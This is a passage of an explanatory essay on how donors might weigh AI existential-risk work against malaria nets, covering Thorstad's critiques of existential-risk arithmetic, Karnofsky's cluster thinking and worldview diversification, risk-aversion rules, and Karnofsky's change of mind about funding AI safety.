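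| Only people alive today count | 8.2 billion | $12,000 | $120,000 | $1.2 million |
| 20% risk in every century | 50 billion | $2,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| 20% for 20 centuries, then 0.1% | 193 billion | $520 | $5,200 | $52,000 |
| 20% for 2 centuries, then 1% | 810 billion | $120 | $1,200 | $12,000 |
| 20% for 2 centuries, then 0.1% | 8 trillion | $12 | $120 | $1,200 |
| Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure | 100 trillion | $1 | $10 | $100 |

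Without any discount, AI work beats malaria nets in every row that includes future people. After a hundredfold discount, it does so only in the last two rows, so a donor skeptical enough to apply that discount should prefer AI work only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is far below 1% per century. The table also leaves out the long-run benefits of saving a child now, which tilts the comparison towards AI work.

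Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. He finds few details about how the greater wisdom that some writers hope for would make people safe. He considers better international cooperation as one example, and argues that uniting everyone would make reducing the risk at most twenty times as important to a government, because several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population.

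Leopold Aschenbrenner argues from an economic model that richer societies will choose to spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, when the main worry is new technology, and that societies may not spend their money as well as the model assumes.

He sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period, for instance by putting one authority in charge of managing every other risk. This is the most important omission for AI work, since many advocates expect a safe superintelligence to end that period, though they still need to show that this is likely.

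Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, makes a related point about Bostrom's claim that removing a millionth of a percentage point of risk would save a hundred million lives. Bostrom treats the whole billion-year future as something we either save or lose now, but the risk recurs every century. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk must average less than about two in a million per century. That is about 100,000 times lower than the 15–20% that many advocates estimate for this century. Nobody alive today can do much about the risk a million years from now, so Thorstad thinks donors should consider the value of reducing the risk in this century alone.

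He recalculated a study of biological risk to show how much this matters. The study assumed that $250 billion would reduce the risk by 1%, another unmeasured effect. Its most favourable estimate was 12.5 cents per year of life saved. Including a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes raises that to $50, and counting only the reduction in this century's risk raises it to $250. The best health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

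*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that even a small chance of a very long future keeps the expected value high, unless a person is almost certain that the risk will never fall close to zero. If a donor gives a 1% chance to Greaves and MacAskill's 100 trillion lives and a 99% chance to a constant 20% risk, the $100 billion programme costs about $95 per expected life. This is a strong reply to Thorstad's simplest model, but discounting the programme's effect a hundredfold would raise the cost to $9,500, which is more than it costs to save a life with bed nets.

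*Extinction risk and longtermism* makes a similar argument about the level of risk. The economist Nicholas Stern used a yearly extinction risk of 0.1%, and Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this is at least ten times too high. At a constant 0.1%, humanity would last 1,000 years on average, and at 0.01% it would last 10,000. Someone who finds the two figures equally credible should average the lifespans and expect 5,500 years. Averaging the risks first would give only about 1,800.

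Both replies are right that a donor should average over possible futures instead of picking the most likely one. But as the average comes to depend on less probable and much longer futures, she is again relying on a small chance of an enormous benefit.

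## How to decide when the estimates are not trusted

Suppose a foundation has $100 million to divide between malaria nets and AI safety work. At GiveWell's estimate of $5,500 per life, nets would save about 18,000 people. An adviser puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% and guesses that $100 million would remove a ten-thousandth of that risk. That gives a 1 in 200,000 chance of preventing extinction, or 41,000 expected lives saved if only people alive today count. Including Greaves and MacAskill's 100 trillion future lives raises the figure to 500 million. The directors still have to divide the money, even though they don't trust the ten-thousandth and have no data to correct it.

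### One long calculation or many short ones

GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), by Karnofsky, contrasts two ways of making decisions. A sequence thinker builds one model, makes her best guess at each step and acts on the result. A cluster thinker considers several perspectives, such as a cost-effectiveness calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects. She limits the influence of each according to how likely it is to hold up under more information and better thinking. So a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times better than another gets no more weight than an equally shaky argument that it is ten times better.

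A sequence thinker can be skeptical too. In Karnofsky's example, she cuts the estimate for a space-colonisation charity by 95% because it is speculative. She then cuts what remains by 75% for doubts about the organisation, by 80% because experts prefer the alternative, and by 95% because the alternative has a better track record. This leaves 1/8,000 of the original estimate. The directors could apply the same discounts to AI work and leave the figure for nets alone, since GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* explains that its analysts mostly adjust key inputs skeptically already. If only present people count, the discounts reduce the estimate for AI work from 41,000 lives to 5, and nets get everything. If future people count too, the estimate falls from 500 million to 62,500, and AI work still gets everything.

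Karnofsky gives no scoring formula for cluster thinking, but a crude one shows how it differs from relying on a single calculation. The adviser's calculation favours AI work, but it is so uncertain that the directors cap it at 1 point. They give AI work 2 more points because people should take precautions against the most threatening risks they can think of, a rule Karnofsky endorses. Nets get 3 points for the record of similar programmes and 2 because researchers can check the results. Nets win by 5 to 3, and adding 100 trillion future people to the calculation doesn't change the score because of the cap. However, the result depends on the points the directors chose. If they had given the precaution rule 5 points, AI work would have won by 6 to 5.

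Karnofsky argues for caps mainly because one bad step can ruin a long calculation. Robin Hanson defended having one's body frozen for later revival with ten propositions, each of which he thought 50–80% likely. Together they give a 0.1–11% chance of success, but one overlooked condition with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being met would make that negligible. Karnofsky also imagines a drunk man who reasons that he should jump from a height. The man shouldn't jump even if he can't find the mistake, because he would be looking for it with the same impaired judgement.

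Sequence thinking lets other people inspect each step, so Karnofsky recommends it for generating and discussing ideas, and cluster thinking for the final choice. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later worked with him, warned that cluster thinkers can easily rationalise. Someone with ten reasons for a view can see one refuted, point to the other nine and never re-examine them.

### Whether a cap settles the answer in advance

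The obvious objection to a cap is that if no speculative argument can carry much weight, the directors have practically rejected AI work before hearing the case for it. Robert Wiblin, commenting on Karnofsky's post, imagined a donor who thinks the solar system is all there is. She gives a space-colonisation charity full marks for importance but still prefers another charity. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger, and her choice stays the same because the space charity already had full marks.

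Wiblin suspected that cluster thinkers are right more often but do less good on average. Suppose nine speculative projects in ten achieve nothing and the tenth does 100 times as much good as an ordinary project. A donor who always chooses the ordinary project makes the better choice nine times out of ten, but over ten choices she does a tenth as much good as a donor who always chooses the speculative one.

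Karnofsky answered that the cap depends on how uncertain an argument is, not on its conclusion. A moderately certain argument can matter a lot, and a highly certain one can outweigh everything else. Advocates can raise the cap by investigating further. He also thought reasoning without a cap has a hidden bias. In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014), he described people who don't feel confident enough to put a charity's chance of saving 10⁵⁰ lives below one in a million. They conclude that it saves 10⁴⁴ lives in expectation, and so become sure it is the best charity because they know so little about its chances.

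Karnofsky's formal defence is weaker. It weights each perspective by the inverse of its variance, as his 2011 formula did. Beckstead tested it with two models, one valuing an action at 1,000, give or take 10, and the other at 10,000, give or take 100. The formula gives a combined value of 1,089. Another commenter, Owen Cotton-Barratt, thought that when two confident models disagree this much, we should conclude that one is badly wrong rather than settle on a value in between. Karnofsky later defended the result as reasonable.

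Cotton-Barratt also noticed that Karnofsky's worked example used medians, although expected value requires means. Karnofsky added a note acknowledging this but maintained that the means follow the same pattern. In one of his models, however, the median was about 22,500 and the mean was over 156 billion. With tails that heavy, a doubtful claim can still dominate an expected value, so the mathematics does not justify a fixed cap.

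The directors can still defend a cap as protection against their own mistakes. To answer the charge that they chose the cap to reach a particular conclusion, they should write down, before they see which option it favours, what evidence would lead them to raise it.

### Checking from several angles

In 2011 GiveWell advised donors with poor information to look for independent ways to check a charity's story instead of refining one estimate. Karnofsky illustrated this with the same model he used for Pascal's mugging, in which a claim of X has an error as large as X. If K independent estimates all give X, the adjusted value is

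K × X / (X² + K)

This can be at most √K/2, where K is the number of estimates. However large the claim, the limit is 0.5 with one estimate, 1 with four, and 2 with sixteen.

Averaging estimates helps much less when they share errors. If the errors in ten estimates have a correlation of 0.5, their average is only as reliable as the average of about 1.8 independent estimates. Many forecasts of AI risk share errors. Surveys and the behaviour of current systems at least provide different kinds of evidence about the size of the risk, but they provide almost no evidence about whether spending $100 million would remove a ten-thousandth of it.

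In practice, GiveWell preferred charities above a certain level of cost-effectiveness but did not use its estimates to rank the ones that passed. If the foundation's threshold is $10,000 per life saved, nets pass at $5,500 and AI work passes at about $2,400. The directors would then choose nets because the evidence for them is much better. This approach fails if AI work, whose estimate nobody can check, really is far better.

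### Dividing the budget between worldviews

A donor can sometimes divide money among competing worldviews instead of choosing one. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) defines a worldview as a set of debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. Open Philanthropy, the foundation he then led, put substantial money behind each worldview it found highly plausible.

He argued partly from diminishing returns. For causes like AI risk, he guessed that ten times as much money does only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good under the best and 1 unit under each of the others. Spreading the money evenly achieves 14 units, while giving it all to the best worldview achieves 10.

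If AI work follows this pattern and nets keep saving lives at $5,500 each, the foundation should put about $57 million into AI work and $43 million into nets. This would save 42,400 lives in expectation, slightly more than the 41,000 from AI work alone. The split still relies on the adviser's guess, and if future people count, the whole budget should go to AI work. Karnofsky accepted that diminishing returns probably can't justify a split when one worldview's opportunities are orders of magnitude better.

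His other argument treats worldviews as people with different values. If they had to agree on a rule before knowing which of them would be rich, they might agree that whichever one became rich would share with the others. With half the foundation's money, AI work would do 81% as much good as with all of it. An equal split also stays the same no matter how many future people the adviser adds to the estimate.

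But the argument doesn't determine how many worldviews to count. If the directors added animal welfare as a third, AI work's share would drop from a half to a third. In a later update, Open Philanthropy suggested giving more to worldviews that have outstanding opportunities by their own standards. That is sensible, but it lets advocates gain a larger share by making larger claims about what their work could achieve.

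### Risk aversion and discounts for weak evidence

A risk-averse donor gives up some expected value to avoid bad results, so her choice depends on which results she considers bad. Rethink Priorities has compared causes under several forms of risk aversion.

One way to model risk aversion is to replace the probability of the better outcome with its square. If the directors mainly want to avoid wasting their money, they apply this to the difference their money makes. The 1 in 200,000 chance becomes 1 in 40 billion, so AI work is worth 0.2 lives, far less than nets. With 100 trillion future lives, AI work is worth 2,500 lives, which is still less than nets. With Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, AI work is worth more.

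If the directors instead want to avoid a terrible outcome for the world, they apply the same rule to humanity's 95% chance of survival. AI work would raise that chance by 0.0005 percentage points, which is worth about 78,000 lives under the rule. Nets are worth about 16,000, because the rule gives less weight to the future in which humanity survives. This kind of risk aversion roughly doubles the advantage of AI work.

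Karnofsky, who was risk-neutral in his own giving, thought that a foundation should be too, because achieving nothing carries no extra penalty like bankruptcy.

People who accept known risks but dislike probabilities with little evidence behind them could use the lowest plausible estimate. If the directors think the chance of preventing extinction might be as low as 1 in 20 million, AI work saves 410 lives in expectation, or 5 million if future people are counted. If they think the work might do nothing, they will never fund it under this rule. The decision then depends on the bottom of the range, which may be harder to judge than the middle.

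### Policies that work at many levels of risk

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. A reader asked whether such policies should also have to help if the risk is high. The question is fair, because a measure can be worthwhile at zero risk and still be far too weak if the risk is 10%.

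Suppose the foundation's AI work would remove one ten-thousandth of the risk, however large the risk is. The work would save nobody if the risk is negligible, 41,000 people in expectation if it is 5%, and 164,000 if it is 20%. Nets would save 18,000 in every case. Directors who want the best result in the worst case should buy nets. Those who want to minimize how far they could fall short of the best choice should put $89 million into AI work, which limits the shortfall to about 16,000 lives.

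Neither rule needs a probability for each level of risk, but the second depends heavily on the highest risk in the range. If the directors don't take any risk above 1% seriously, AI work saves at most 8,200 people and nets are better at every level of risk they consider.

| Method | Only people alive today count | 100 trillion future lives count |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, no discount | All to AI work | All to AI work |
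| Expected value, 8,000-fold discount on AI work | All to nets | All to AI work |
| Cluster thinking, with the points above | Nets | Nets |
| Threshold, then strength of evidence | Nets | Nets |
| Worldviews with diminishing returns | $57 million to AI work | All to AI work |
| Equal shares for two worldviews | $50 million each | $50 million each |
| Averse to making no difference | All to nets | All to nets |
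| Averse to a bad outcome for the world | All to AI work | All to AI work |
| Best worst case | All to nets | All to nets |
| Smallest possible shortfall | $89 million to AI work | Almost all to AI work |

### Karnofsky's change of mind

Karnofsky faced a similar choice about real money in 2012. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, a charity that worked on making advanced AI safe. The institute, now called MIRI, hoped to design an AI whose goals matched human values. Karnofsky thought such an AI would still have a more than 90% chance of turning out disastrously, even if experts had checked a proof of its safety. He also thought the institute had overlooked "tool" AI, which would display options for people to choose from, as Google Maps does, instead of acting on them. He considered the institute's picture of the future too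 specific and gave its theory a more than 90% chance of proving irrelevant or unimportant.

He had doubts about the organisation too. It had few impressive endorsements and rarely tested itself against measurable goals. A thief had also taken about $119,000 in a year when its budget was $541,000. He again rejected the argument that any chance of success was enough, but called reducing existential risk a promising cause. He said better endorsements or achievements might change his mind, and promised to read up to 50,000 words of official replies.

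Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016) describes how Karnofsky changed his mind about AI risk. He had assumed that every important subject has experts, and that their silence on this one meant they knew of strong counterarguments. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he came to think that most AI researchers had not taken an interest in the question. When Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Karnofsky thought its message was much like the institute's and expected AI researchers to ignore or dismiss it. Instead it attracted favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that the problem was real. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and none used his argument about tools. Progress in machine learning also made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools.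 After a conference in early 2015, he concluded that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

Much of this fits his 2011 method, which lets independent checks raise a doubtful estimate. He had made a testable prediction, and it was wrong. Suppose he had been 80% sure that strong counterarguments existed, and had given the book a 10% chance of a good reception if they did and 50% if they didn't. The good reception should then have lowered his confidence in those counterarguments from 80% to 44%. He published no such figures, so nobody can check whether he changed his view by the right amount.

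Karnofsky also changed how much weight he gave to different kinds of evidence. Reading history persuaded him that abstract reasoning had a better record than he had thought. Jeremy Bentham, for example, used simple logic to reach views far ahead of his time, such as support for equal rights for women. Karnofsky became less inclined to treat a lack of expert support as evidence against an idea. People who can revise their weights like this can justify many different conclusions.

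Karnofsky may also have counted some evidence twice. He trusted the effective altruism community more because it had recognised AI risk early, and he took AI risk more seriously partly because he trusted the community. He acknowledged that his changes of view had influenced one another, but he considered his changing social circle a relatively minor factor.

Most of Karnofsky's new evidence was about whether the danger was real. The 2011 method estimates the value of a donation, which also depends on how much the money reduces the danger, and he gave no measurement of that. He had already written in 2014 that his framework could not settle where to give and did not rule out charities working to prevent extinction. So the method allowed his change of mind but did not require it. It did rule out relying on a tiny chance of a huge payoff, and he continued to follow that rule. By 2016 he believed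 that MIRI's key staff rarely argued that way and generally gave positive reasons for probabilities of at least 1% or 10%.

Karnofsky did not commit everything to AI. In 2016 he still thought that donors with little time could reasonably support GiveWell's top charities, and that people who kept his old view might still be reasonable. The New York Times' *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky* introduced him as the person who best represents effective altruism's "dual and sometimes warring impulses" toward measured results and speculative threats.

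Karnofsky later wrote about AI on his blog, Cold Takes, and left Open Philanthropy in April 2024. The Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century* covered whether he regretted the foundation's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Nobody has measured whether that grant raised or lowered the risk of catastrophe, so donors can't use its results to judge whether he was right to change his mind.
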